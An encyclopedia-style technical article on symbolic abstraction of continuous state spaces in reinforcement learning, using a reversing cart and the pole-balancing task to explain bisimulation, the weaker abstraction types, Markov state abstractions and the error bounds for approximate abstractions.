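# Symbolic abstraction of continuous state spaces in reinforcement learning

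## Continuous states, learned policies and symbols

Symbolic abstraction in reinforcement learning groups a continuous range of situations into a finite number of named sets. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Many tasks involve inputs that vary continuously or nearly so, such as positions, speeds, joint angles or camera images. A short list of distinct situations, such as "the door is open", is easier to use in planning programs and logics, and easier for people to understand. Symbolic abstraction produces such a list but discards the differences between situations that share a name.

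### A pole on a cart

Pole balancing is a small task that researchers have used since the 1960s. A cart runs along a short track with a pole hinged to its top, and at each moment a controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The attempt ends when the pole falls or the cart reaches the end of the track. The state consists of four numbers that completely describe the situation: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

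Such a task is usually formalized as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, a discount factor γ and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The velocities therefore belong in the state, since a single photograph of the cart shows where the pole is but not which way it is swinging. Including the last few observations in the state usually supplies the missing information.

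A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes at random with fixed probabilities. To compare policies one needs a score, and the score is the value function, the reward that the agent can expect to collect from state s onward if it follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ^2 r_2 + … | s_0 = s ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up and γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37, and the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Abel writes V* for the value of the best possible policy, and Q*(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

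With few states, a learning program could keep a table with one row per state and update a row each time the agent visits that state. In the pole task, the agent almost never encounters exactly the same four numbers twice, so the table would have endless rows with almost no data in any of them. The alternatives are to train a neural network that maps the four numbers to an action or to group the states.

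### Cells and symbols

An abstraction function, φ, maps each ground state (a state of the original problem) to one of finitely many abstract states, or cells. Abel's example is an agent in an empty hallway, N squares wide and M squares long, with the exit at the far end. Only the distance to the exit matters, so a φ that ignores the sideways coordinate reduces the N × M states to M, and the best route in the smaller problem is still a best route through the hallway.

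Now merge only one row of squares and leave the others alone. A step forward from the merged cell lands in a different square depending on where in the row the agent stood, and the cell no longer holds that information. The abstract model has to average. Abel gives each ground state in a cell a weight w(s), with the weights in a cell adding up to 1, and sets

T_φ(c′ | c, a) = Σ_{s in c} w(s) Σ_{s′ in c′} T(s′ | s, a)

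for cells c and c′. The prediction suits an agent whose position in the row follows the weights, and can be wrong for an agent standing in any particular square. A bisimulation, a grouping in which all states of a cell earn the same rewards and move to each cell with the same probabilities, avoids the problem.

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) defines a symbol, which differs slightly from a cell, as a name for both a set of ground states and a test that a robot can run in any state to check whether that state is in the set. For instance, AtTable13 names all the states in which the robot counts as being near a certain table. The link from the name to the set is the symbol's grounding. Logical operations on the names must match operations on the sets, with "and" corresponding to intersection, "or" to union and "not" to complement. When they match, a program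 can reason using only the names.

Each state belongs to only one cell but can fall under many symbols. A list of n symbols sorts the states into at most 2^n cells, one for each combination of true and false. Konidaris and colleagues describe a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock. If the robot has skills for approaching, grasping and unlocking, four symbols are enough: near the key, next to the lock, holding the key, and lock open. These symbols give at most sixteen cells, both for a toy robot on a small grid and for a real one with cameras and motors.

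This definition does not give a symbol the meaning of an ordinary word. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the tokens inside a program come to mean anything, a question that became known as the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018) warn that many scholars confuse such tokens with the symbols of human society, whose meaning shifts with context and community. A set of states and a test determine what a symbol refers to for the robot, but a person might draw the boundary differently.

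### Operators and options

For planning, the symbols need rules that describe how actions change them. The classic form comes from STRIPS, a robot planning system that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. A rule in this form, an operator, lists what must be true before an action and what the action makes true or false. The example that Konidaris and colleagues use is a door:

```
OpenDoor(x)
   requires:      DoorUnlocked(x), DoorClosed(x)
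   makes true:    nothing
   makes false:   DoorClosed(x)
```

Anything the operator does not list stays unchanged. DoorUnlocked and DoorClosed are predicates, symbols with a slot for an object, so the same operator applies to DoorA, DoorB and every other door. Most general-purpose planners read such descriptions in a common file format, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A PDDL problem adds a starting situation and a goal, and the planner searches for a sequence of operators that leads from the start to the goal.

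Opening a door may take a robot hundreds of motor commands. Reinforcement learning can group these commands into an option, or skill, which has three parts: a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow once started, and a condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening doors would start within reach of a handle, move the arm, and stop when the door is open. Options shorten plans, but the states between them are still continuous, so a planner needs symbols for the states where each option can start and the states where it can end.

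### What a finite vocabulary is for

The oldest reason for using symbols is to search over long horizons. Attali, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete State-Action Abstraction via the Successor Representation*, note that classical algorithms for discrete spaces are better understood than continuous ones and have stronger guarantees. A graph search such as Dijkstra's algorithm records the states it has explored, while a reinforcement learner may revisit the same region many times. The gain can be large. Konidaris and colleagues used a simulated playroom where an agent with an eye, a hand and a marker has to operate a light switch, buttons, a ball and a bell until a toy monkey cries out. They derived 20 symbols from 33 continuous features, and an off-the-shelf planner found the 13-step solution in under 3 milliseconds. The same symbols can be used for new goals in the same room,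 but *Learning Portable Representations* describes their grounding in the current task as a major shortcoming of this framework.

Symbols are suitable for planning only if each operator's skill works from every ground state that satisfies the operator's preconditions, and every state in which the skill can stop satisfies the operator's stated effects. Otherwise, a plan that is valid in the symbolic model can fail partway through execution.

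Logical specification instead needs a symbol for the property in question, with its boundary in the right place. Proving that the cart never comes within ten centimeters of the end of its track requires cells with a boundary at ten centimeters. A cell that contains both safe and unsafe states cannot settle the question, even if it works well for planning. The proof must also cover states that the agent seldom visits. *Symbolic State Partitioning for Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, Varshosaz and colleagues, 2024) lists easier safety assurance, for instance through formal verification, among the advantages of policies learned over discrete states. Stating a goal is easier than proving a property. Yan, Toro Icarte and McIlraith want people to have simple ways to direct agents to many different goals, and for that purpose they accept symbolic models that represent the environment inexactly.

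A human reader needs few symbols, with short, familiar groundings, and can tolerate some imprecision at their boundaries. A planner's needs are very different, as the playroom shows. The program that built the playroom's PDDL file gave the symbols names like "symbol17", and a reader has to look up the grounding to learn that this one means a music volume between 0.3 and 1.0. In a further test, Konidaris and colleagues learned the sets from 5,000 positive and negative examples per skill instead of writing them by hand as before. The learned test for pressing the green button is easy to recognize as "hand and eye over the button, light on", but it was useless for planning because one limit came out as 0.0459 instead of 0.05. When a starting set is too narrow by even that much, the planner rejects a chain of skills that would have worked.

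### Why a uniform grid fails

The simplest way to make cells is to cut every dimension into equal intervals. With k intervals in each of d dimensions, the grid has k^d cells. Ten intervals per dimension give the pole task 10^4 cells, so a table covering its two actions has a manageable 20,000 entries. The playroom's 33 features give 10^33 cells. An agent that visited a billion new cells every second would need more than two million times the age of the universe to see them all. The 33 features are determined by only 19 underlying variables, but a grid over those would still have an impractical 10^19 cells. Images are worse, since even a picture of ten by ten pixels, each only black or white, has about 10^30 possible states.

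Equal intervals also put the boundaries in the wrong places. Ghaffari and colleagues describe a mouse in a rectangular room, with a piece of cheese right beside a trap. The mouse loses 1 point per step and 1,000 points in the trap. If one cell covers both the cheese and the trap, no policy over cells can seek the cheese and avoid the trap. If the trap is a hundredth of the room's width and height, a uniform grid needs 10,000 cells to isolate it, nearly all of them covering open floor that doesn't need such fine division. A few rectangles of different sizes would be enough. Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that coarse partitions give unreliable policies and fine ones make learning slow.

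### From BOXES to learned symbols

In the first learning systems, people set the boundaries. BOXES, which Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers published in 1968, divided the four dimensions of the pole task into intervals and stored one setting in each resulting box, push left or push right. After every failure, the program revised the settings and tried again. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto (1985) used 162 regions for the same task, about a sixtieth of the number in a uniform grid with ten intervals per dimension. The designer's knowledge of the problem made this smaller number possible. Hougen, Gini and Slagle observed that many classic systems relied on a partition fixed in advance, and compared fixed partitions with learned ones for backing up a trailer.

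There are many ways to learn a partition, and Abel surveys several of them. Andrew Moore's Parti-Game splits cells where the agent needs to explore further, but it requires a known goal, deterministic movement and a simple local controller. McCallum's U-Tree uses statistical tests to decide which features should distinguish one state from another. Other methods place reference points throughout the space and assign each state to the nearest one. Kröse and Van Dam used this approach to help a robot avoid obstacles.

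Planning research had the opposite gap. It had operators and efficient search, but a person almost always supplied the symbols. The two lines of research met when researchers began to derive symbols from a robot's skills. In 2014, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez proved in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* that a planner needs symbols only for the conditions under which each action can start and the results it can have. Their 2018 paper applied the idea to a physical robot, which learned its own symbols from point clouds, map locations and joint angles. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning have since applied neural networks to the same problem. Attali and colleagues train a network to assign observations to a fixed number of cells and then train options that travel between neighboring cells. Ghaffari and colleagues take their cells from the branches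 in the program that simulates the environment.

### Abstracting an environment or a policy

Most of these methods abstract an environment. The model they aim for has to cover every available action, including foolish ones, because a planner may want to combine actions in ways that nobody has tried. A different undertaking starts from one trained policy and looks for a small model of how that policy behaves. Once the policy is fixed, the choice of action drops out and the MDP becomes a plain chain of states, with transition probabilities

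T^π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a).

A model of this chain can leave out actions the policy never takes. It therefore doesn't help with planning for a new goal, and retraining the policy makes it outdated. A model of the environment remains valid after retraining, but its cells may group together states in which the policy acts differently, hiding the decisions a person wanted to inspect.

Sammut and Michie (1991), in *Controlling a Black-Box Simulation of a Spacecraft*, report an early case of abstracting a policy. They pooled what BOXES had learned over many runs of the pole task and simplified the boxes into readable rules. The rules check the pole's angular velocity, then its angle, then the cart's velocity, then its position, and the first quantity beyond its threshold determines the push. Another researcher had derived a rule with the same logical structure from the equations of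 motion, which BOXES did not have.

Sammut and Michie then adapted the rule by hand to a simulated satellite whose workings a client kept secret. The first version steadied the satellite in 8,700 seconds and used 11.2 units of propellant. Its strict order of checks allowed only one thruster to fire at a time, so they split it into one rule per axis, which cut the time to 4,090 seconds and the propellant to 7.68 units. Replacing full thrust with graded thrust cut the propellant to 1.66 units but raised the time to 5,290 seconds. This is one simulation and less than two days' work by the people who built the method, so it is thin evidence for readable policies in general. It does show that they can make a fault easier to find, since anyone could see the order of the checks in a dozen lines of rules.

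The distinction between the two tasks is not always clear. Attali and colleagues set out to abstract an environment, but they group states by where the agent tends to go next, which depends on the policy that gathered the data. In a simulation of two connected rooms, they compared a random walk with the same walk plus a skill for following walls. Adding the skill changed which states counted as similar, though the rooms were the same.

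## What a discrete abstraction must preserve

Two states can share a cell if nothing that matters later depends on which of them the agent was in. Researchers have formalized this condition in several ways, and they disagree about what matters. The strictest definition requires every action to have the same consequences in both states, while the loosest requires only that the same action be best in both. The example of a cart that nobody steers shows most of the differences between these definitions.

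### A cart that reverses at each end

The cart runs on a track ten units long. Its position is any number in [0, 10), its speed is +1 or −1, and it moves one unit per step. When it reaches the last unit at either end, it spends one step reversing, during which its position stays the same and its speed changes sign.

Suppose an abstraction has only two cells, the left half and the right half of the track, and all states are equally likely. Only carts between 4 and 5 that are moving right leave the left half on the next step. That range covers a fifth of the left half's positions, and half of the velocities point right, so the estimated chance of crossing is 0.1 per step.

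A cart that has just entered the left half needs four steps to reach the left end, one to reverse, four to come back and one more to cross, so it stays exactly ten steps. The two-cell model gives it a 0.1 chance of leaving on the next step, which is impossible. The model also gives it a 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35 chance of still being there after ten steps, when it has certainly left. The model still has the correct averages, with a mean stay of 1/0.1 = 10 steps and half the cart's time spent on each side, so a test that compared only long-run averages would not detect these errors.

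Twenty cells remove the error. Cut the track into unit intervals, pair each interval with the sign of the speed, and write (3, +) for a cart between 3 and 4 that is moving right. The rules are then

```
(i, +) → (i+1, +)    for i = 0 to 8
(9, +) → (9, −)
(i, −) → (i−1, −)    for i = 9 down to 1
(0, −) → (0, +)
```

Carts at 3.1 and 3.7 move to 4.1 and 4.7, which are in the same cell, and they will share a cell at every later step.

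### Bisimulation

The twenty cells satisfy the condition that the field calls bisimulation. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, write it as two equations. States s1 and s2 may share a cell only if, for every action a,

R(s1, a) = R(s2, a)

and, for every action a and every cell c′,

Σ_{s′ in c′} T(s′ | s1, a) = Σ_{s′ in c′} T(s′ | s2, a).

With continuous states, an integral replaces the sum. The second equation compares the probabilities of arriving in each cell, so the two states need not lead to the same ground states. It also makes the definition circular, because whether two states may share a cell depends on the boundaries of all the other cells, so one has to test a whole partition at once. When a partition passes, every state in a cell has the same sums, so every choice of the weights w(s) in the abstract transition function gives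 the same model.

Many partitions can meet these requirements, including the useless one that puts every state in its own cell. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that starts from any partition and finds the coarsest subdivision of it that meets them. The resulting minimal MDP can be used to solve the original. Givan, Dean and Greig developed the theory further in 2003.

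The reward determines how coarse the abstraction can be. If the cart earns a reward only in [9, 10), any two of the twenty cells differ in when the coming rewards arrive, so no coarser grouping is exact. If it earns the reward at both ends, each cell can merge with its mirror image, such as (3, +) with (6, −), and ten cells are enough. If it earns nothing anywhere, a single cell covering the whole track satisfies both equations but is useless for prediction. Predicting which half the cart is in therefore requires grouped states to share a "left" or "right" label as well as the reward. This brings the count back to twenty, since any two cells in the same half differ in when the cart next crosses the middle.

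Comparing only the reward sequences that follow from each action sequence can miss differences that matter to an agent that observes the state. For example, a player might call heads or tails in two games, one where the coin lands in plain view before the call and one where it lands afterward. For any fixed list of calls, the chance of winning is one half in both games, but a player who can look at the coin always wins the first. Bisimulation separates the two starting states because only the first game's leads to states in which the right call is already settled. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup compare bisimulation with a sequence-based equivalence of this kind and find that the relation between them changes with how much of the state the agent can observe.

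Other research communities arrived at the same condition by different routes. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, use coalgebra, a branch of mathematics that describes a system by what it can do in one step. In their terms, an exact abstraction is a homomorphism, which means that taking a step and then applying φ gives the same distribution over cells as applying φ and then taking a step in the abstract model. They prove that this requirement and the two equations above give the same groupings of states. This explains why training a neural network so that its code for the present state predicts the reward and the next code can recover a bisimulation without computing distances between states.

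Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact abstraction always predicts the next observation correctly, but that an abstraction that does so need not be exact. In the cart with a reward at the right end, four cells are enough to give the present reward and the next one without error: (8, +), (9, +), (9, −), and a fourth cell for the other seventeen states. But only one of those seventeen, (7, +), leads to (8, +), so from the fourth cell the model cannot predict the reward two steps ahead.

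### Keeping only values or actions

A bisimulation can be much larger than a task requires, because it preserves the consequences of bad actions as accurately as those of good ones. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman grouped the weaker conditions that researchers had been using, along with bisimulation, into five types. They call bisimulation model-irrelevance. Their *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarizes what each type guarantees. Planning here means solving the abstract MDP and using its best policy in the original problem. Q-learning is a standard method that, after each step of experience, moves its estimate Q(φ(s), a) toward r + γ max_{a′} Q(φ(s′), a′).

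| States in one cell share | Planning over cells | Q-learning over cells |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each cell, for every action (model-irrelevance) | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy (Q^π) | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The optimal value of every action (Q*) | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
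| The best action and its value (a*) | Optimal | May not converge unless the agent's behavior is fixed, but its best-looking actions are optimal |
| The best action (π*) | Can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

In Abel's restatement of the theorem, any grouping that meets the condition in one row also meets the conditions in all the rows below it, so lower rows allow coarser cells.

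Planning can still produce correct values when grouped states share only their values. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent has no choice of action in either of two states. The first gives an immediate reward of 0.9 and nothing later. The second gives no immediate reward but leads to a state that gives a reward of 1. Both have a value of 0.9. A cell that mixes them equally has a reward of 0.45 and a one-half chance of leading to the state with reward 1, so its value is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. This is the correct value for both states, although the cell's reward and transition probabilities match neither. Zhang and colleagues observe that, under value equivalence in general, differences in immediate reward and in what follows can cancel in the total, in which case the one-step behavior is lost.

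It is not enough for the states in a cell to share a best action. Suppose an agent at a fork loses 1 point by going left and nothing by going right. Each path ends at a door, and the best action at either door is to open it. There are 10 points behind the left door and none behind the right. Grouping by best action merges the two doors, so both paths lead to the same cell, and a planner goes right to avoid losing a point. The cells can still express the optimal policy, "left, then open", but the abstract model gives the planner no reason to choose it. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which looks for good policies directly and needs no values for the cells, may still work with such a grouping. Abel similarly notes that an agent cannot learn a good policy its cells are unable to express, but may fail to learn one they can express.

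Walsh and colleagues use a small grid world to illustrate how abstractions differ in what they preserve. Each state has coordinates X and Y, plus a color and a counter that can each take d values. One action raises the counter and carries a penalty of 1. Another changes the color and carries a penalty of 1 plus the current color's number. Neither action is worth taking, but an abstraction that preserves the optimal value of every action must still keep the color, because the penalty for changing it depends on the current color. Preserving only the best action and its value requires just X and Y, so the number of abstract states doesn't depend on d, while the number of original states grows with d². Grouping states by best action alone keeps only X, and planning with the resulting abstraction gives a suboptimal policy.

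### When the goal changes

The transition equation of a bisimulation does not include the reward, so the old cells remain exact for any new reward that is the same for all states within each cell. The cart's twenty cells remain exact for a reward in any unit of the track, or for one that depends on the direction of travel. A reward in [9.5, 10) would require splitting them. The ten mirrored cells are exact for fewer rewards. They are exact when both ends give a reward, but if only the right end does, the cell that pairs (9, +) with (0, −) contains one state with a reward and one without.

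The four weaker types can fail when the reward changes, because they compare values or best actions under the old reward. In the grid world of Walsh and colleagues, a new task that rewarded reaching a certain color would make color matter again. A robot with one permanent task can safely plan with cells that preserve either Q* or the best action and its value, but a planner that has to accept new goals needs a bisimulation in which grouped states agree on every fact a goal might depend on.

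In an intermediate case, the goals vary but come from a known family. Walsh and colleagues sample a set of tasks, solve them, and record which features the abstraction needs in each one. When a new task arrives, they keep every feature that any sampled task needed and drop the rest. If the sample is large enough, planning in the new task is optimal for every type of abstraction except grouping by best action. If the sample is small or the new task is unusual, a feature that matters may be missing. Finding these features also takes a lot of computation, because a grouping based on Q* requires the solution of each sampled task, while a bisimulation requires only its model. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same case with abstractions whose guarantee holds with respect to a distribution of tasks.

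### What a coarser model has to carry

In the two-cell cart model, the chance of moving to the right half depends on more than the present cell. It is 0.1 if we know only that the cart is in the left half, but 1 if the cart entered that half nine steps ago and 0 if it entered more recently. The two cells therefore lack the Markov property, even though the ground states have it. Starre and colleagues describe the general situation as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent observes φ(s) instead of s, and φ(s) can be the same for several states.

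One remedy is to remember the past. If the model records how long ago the cart last crossed the middle, its predictions are exact again. But ten possible times in each of two halves make twenty combinations, so this saves nothing. In other problems, remembering any fixed number of past steps is not enough. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four states, two of which share a cell. One action takes the agent into this cell from either side and keeps it there, and the other takes it out. Where the agent comes out depends on the side from which it entered, but it may have repeated the first action so many times that the remembered steps no longer include its entry. An exact model would have to carry a belief, which is a probability for each ground state given the full history.

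Another remedy is to keep the averaged probabilities and accept that they are wrong for individual cases. These averages depend on which runs produced the data. If every run starts at the left end with the cart moving right and stops when it crosses the middle, the cart spends five steps in the left half and crosses on one of them, so the estimated probability of crossing is 0.2 instead of 0.1. As an agent learns, its policy changes, and so do the averages. Starre and colleagues report that estimates of an abstract model converge if the policy stays fixed or if the cells form a bisimulation. Without such conditions, treating the cells as Markov can lead to policies that are far from optimal. Allen and colleagues cite a stronger result, from the 2018 work on lifelong learning, that an algorithm that makes a limited number of mistakes in the original MDP can make arbitrarily many in the abstract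 one.

The third possibility is nondeterminism. The model lists which cells can follow each cell and attaches no probabilities. Suppose the cells are the ten unit intervals of the track, without the sign of the speed. From [5, 6) the cart can go to [4, 5) or [6, 7). This model is enough to prove that a cart in [5, 6) cannot reach [9, 10) in fewer than four steps. The cart always gets there eventually, but the model is not enough to prove it, because it also allows a cart that moves back and forth between two intervals forever. In software verification, Grumberg's *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* distinguishes weak from strong preservation. Under weak preservation, a property that holds in the abstract model also holds in the original. Strong preservation adds the converse, so a property that fails in the abstract model also fails in the original. The ten intervals preserve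 properties of all paths only weakly, so a failed proof may mean only that the cells are too coarse.

Models that give an interval for each probability fall between averages and plain nondeterminism. Starre and colleagues describe planners that assume the worst value in each interval, as if an opponent chose it. This works well when the states in a cell differ only slightly. In the two-cell cart model, the cart is certain to cross from some states and certain not to from others, so the interval for crossing runs from 0 to 1 and the opponent can keep the cart in the left half forever.

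### Training a network to stay Markov

When the input is images, nobody can write down T and check the equations. Allen and colleagues instead derive conditions that a neural network can be trained to satisfy using recorded steps. They call an abstraction Markov if adding any amount of history does not change the belief over ground states given the current abstract state. This is stricter than requiring the abstract process to be Markov. If every ground state maps to the same abstract state, the abstract process is trivially Markov, but past observations and actions would still help identify the current ground state.

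They prove that two conditions together are sufficient, provided that they hold for every policy that acts on abstract states alone. The first concerns actions. Given the abstract states before and after a step, one must be able to infer which action the agent took exactly as well as from the ground states. The second concerns a ratio. For ground states x and abstract states z,

P(z′ | z) / P(z′) = P(x′ | z) / P(x′)

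for every x′ in z′. Each side measures how much likelier an arrival becomes once one knows the previous abstract state.

The ratio shows that dividing the cart's track into two halves loses information. The cart has only one action, so the condition on actions holds automatically. Let z and z′ both be the left half. The left side of the equation is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The right side is 0.1/0.05 = 2 for a cart arriving in (3, −), and 0 for one arriving in (4, −), because a cart can get there only from the right half. Neither value equals 1.8, so the equation fails. The condition on actions also holds in the example with four states, where the abstraction is again not Markov, so that condition is not sufficient by itself.

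For training, each condition becomes a prediction task on the network's codes. One small network f receives the codes of two consecutive states and predicts the action between them, with the loss

L_Inv = −(1/N) Σ_i log f(a_i | φ(x_i′), φ(x_i)).

A second network receives pairs of codes and learns to distinguish real consecutive pairs from shuffled ones. If it assigns a probability p that a pair is real, p/(1 − p) estimates the ratio in the second condition. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, with an optional third term that penalizes large jumps between consecutive codes. It does not require rewards or image reconstruction. Methods that only predict the next code have a known failure in which every state gets the same code. That solution does poorly here because a constant code contains no information about actions.

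Allen and colleagues first tested this on a six-by-six grid that the agent saw only as noisy images. Training on random movement without rewards produced codes whose clusters recovered the layout of the grid. An agent that then learned a navigation task from these codes did as well as one that received its true coordinates. Training with the action loss alone worked about equally well, so this experiment gives no evidence that the ratio is needed in practice. On a set of simulated control tasks with camera images, adding the combined loss to a strong existing method made learning faster on four tasks and slower on one, though final scores were mostly the same.

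These scores measure how useful the codes are, which is only indirect evidence that they are Markov. The proof requires both conditions to hold exactly, but training achieves them only approximately. The proof also assumes that each observation identifies the underlying state, which a single photograph of a moving cart would not do. The codes are points in a continuous space, so converting them to a finite set of cells would take a further step.

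### All policies or only one

A bisimulation covers every action, including those a trained agent never takes. Suppose the cart earns a reward at both ends, so that ten mirrored cells are exact, but it also has a brake that can hold it still for a step only in [3, 4). Braking has an effect in (3, +) and none in its mirror image (6, −), so the two must be separated. Then (2, +) and (7, −) must also be separated, because they lead to different cells, and the splitting continues around the whole track until there are twenty cells again. If the policy never brakes, the ten extra cells represent only differences that never occur.

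The alternative is to compare states under one policy π. T^π, the transition probabilities of the Markov chain that π produces, replaces T in the second equation, and rewards averaged over the policy's actions replace R in the first. For a cart that never brakes, ten cells are exact in this sense. Castro introduced this single-policy version in 2020. Allen and colleagues consider full bisimulation too strong, because it constrains the cells for policies that the agent may never use, and the single-policy version too weak, because the cells need revising whenever the policy changes during learning. They instead compare states under the policies that act alike in all states of a cell. Dean, Givan and Leach, in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, likewise allow partitions whose states behave approximately alike under only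 some policies.

An exact abstraction of the environment can also describe the behavior of individual policies. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, connecting a policy to the environment turns a system that accepts actions into one that runs by itself. They show that an exact abstraction stays exact after this step if the policy chooses its actions from observations that the abstraction preserves. The values 3.2 and 3.7 fall in the same one of the twenty cells, so the cells cannot exactly describe a policy that brakes at 3.2 but not at 3.7.

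A grouping of states can hide a policy's decisions, whether it was made to model the environment or made for that policy alone. Two states may lead to the same rewards and the same cells even though the policy steers left in one and right in the other. Requiring grouped states to share the policy's chosen action as well prevents this.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that safety properties, value functions and bisimulations carry over between the original system and an exact abstraction of it. One of their theorems requires every abstract state to correspond to at least one ground state, because behavior starting from an abstract state without one has no counterpart in the original system. These results concern exact abstractions, and a small change in the dynamics can make an abstraction inexact. If the cart moved 1.01 units per step instead of 1, a cart at 2.995 would jump over [3, 4),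 and the twenty-cell abstraction would predict the wrong next cell for about one position in a hundred.

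## How much error a coarse abstraction causes

Changing the cart's step from 1 unit to 1.01 made an exact abstraction inexact. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) describes this sensitivity as a general weakness of bisimulation, because transition probabilities usually come from experiments or estimates and are seldom exact.

A continuous space may have no two states that are exactly equivalent. Suppose the cart's reward at each step is its position divided by 10, so that it rises from 0 at the left end to almost 1 at the right. Different positions now earn different rewards, and an exact abstraction needs a separate cell for every state. The twenty cells still approximate the rewards well, because rewards within a cell differ by less than 0.1. The overall error depends on how much these differences add up to over many steps.

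### A distance between states

A bisimulation metric gives every pair of states a distance, d, which is zero exactly when the two are bisimilar. Ferns and colleagues first published one for MDPs in 2004. In the form that *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses, d is the solution of

d(s1, s2) = max_a [ |R(s1, a) − R(s2, a)| + γ W_d( T(· | s1, a), T(· | s2, a) ) ]

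The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second compares the two distributions over next states using W_d, the Wasserstein distance, also called the Kantorovich distance. W_d is the least average distance, measured by d, that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The factor γ discounts this term because it concerns the future. The maximum means that the action on which two states differ most determines the distance between them.

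Since d appears on both sides, one solves the equation by starting with d = 0 for every pair and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. After one round, d holds the differences in immediate reward. After two, it also includes the discounted differences one step later, and so on. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the process converges to a single solution.

The cart moves deterministically, so the Wasserstein term is the distance between the two next states. Carts at 3.1 and 3.6 moving in the same direction stay half a unit apart, so their rewards differ by 0.05 at every step. With γ = 0.9, their distance under the metric is 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5. The optimal values of two states never differ by more than this distance, and here they differ by exactly 0.5.

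Bisimulation can separate two states because of a tiny difference in their transition probabilities, even when a bisimulation metric places them close together. In an example adapted from Ferns and colleagues, states s and t earn the same reward and lead either to v, where there is a reward, or to u, where there is none. The chance of reaching v is 0.50 from s and 0.51 from t. Bisimulation separates s from t just as it would if the chances were 0 and 1. The metric depends on how much probability must be moved between u and v to turn one distribution into the other, which here is only 0.01. If d(u, v) = 1 and γ = 0.9, the distance between s and t is 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009.

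Total variation is a simpler choice than Wasserstein. It measures how much probability the two distributions place on different states, regardless of how similar those states are. Under total variation, carts that land at 4.1 and 4.2 are as far apart as carts that land at opposite ends of the track.

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, extend the metric to continuous states. They assume finitely many actions, bounded rewards, and rewards and transition probabilities that change continuously with the state. A reward that jumps, as at a goal, is easy to replace with a smooth one that is almost the same. Jumps in the dynamics are harder to remove. The cart has one near the end of its track, where a cart at 8.99 moves on and a cart at 9 turns back. (The equation still has a solution for the cart, because its motion involves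 no chance.)

Computing the metric takes a lot of work, because every pair of states needs its own sand-moving problem for every action in every round, and a thousand states form about half a million pairs. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives a worst-case running time on the order of |S|^3 log |S| steps for each problem, where |S| is the number of states. It contrasts this with the single linear program, with |S| variables, that finds the optimal values directly. Anyone with enough computing power to find the exact metric can therefore usually solve the original problem, so the metric is more useful in proofs and as a target for faster approximations.

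### The cost of merging similar states

An agent that plans with merged states may choose worse actions. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, bound the resulting loss for MDPs with finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The agent solves the abstract MDP and follows its best policy, π_φ, in the original one. If the states in each cell have optimal action values Q* within ε of each other for every action, then for every ground state s

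V*(s) − V^{π_φ}(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)^2

whatever weights the abstract model gives to the states in a cell.

The proof has three stages. Averaging over a cell shifts an action's value by at most ε. Planning repeats this averaging at every future step, so the abstract action values are off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The agent may then overrate a poor action by that amount and underrate the best one by as much, so one choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. If the agent makes such a choice at every step, the discounted losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

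Cells in which all states lie within bisimulation distance ε of each other meet this condition, because their Q* values then differ by at most ε as well. But checking Q* directly means having solved the problem already. A more practical condition asks that rewards in a cell differ by at most ε, and that the chances of reaching each cell do too. The original bound for this case had (1 − γ)^3 in the denominator. Abel reports that other researchers later found a mistake in the proof and tightened the bound to

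2ε (1 + γ(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)^2

where N is the number of cells. N appears because small differences accumulate. With 1,000 cells, a difference of 0.001 in the chance of reaching each one can add up to 1.

Abel and colleagues also bound the loss for two criteria that compare states by how value is distributed among their actions. The proof for one replaces e^x with 1 + x, which is accurate only for small x, so that guarantee is less secure than the others.

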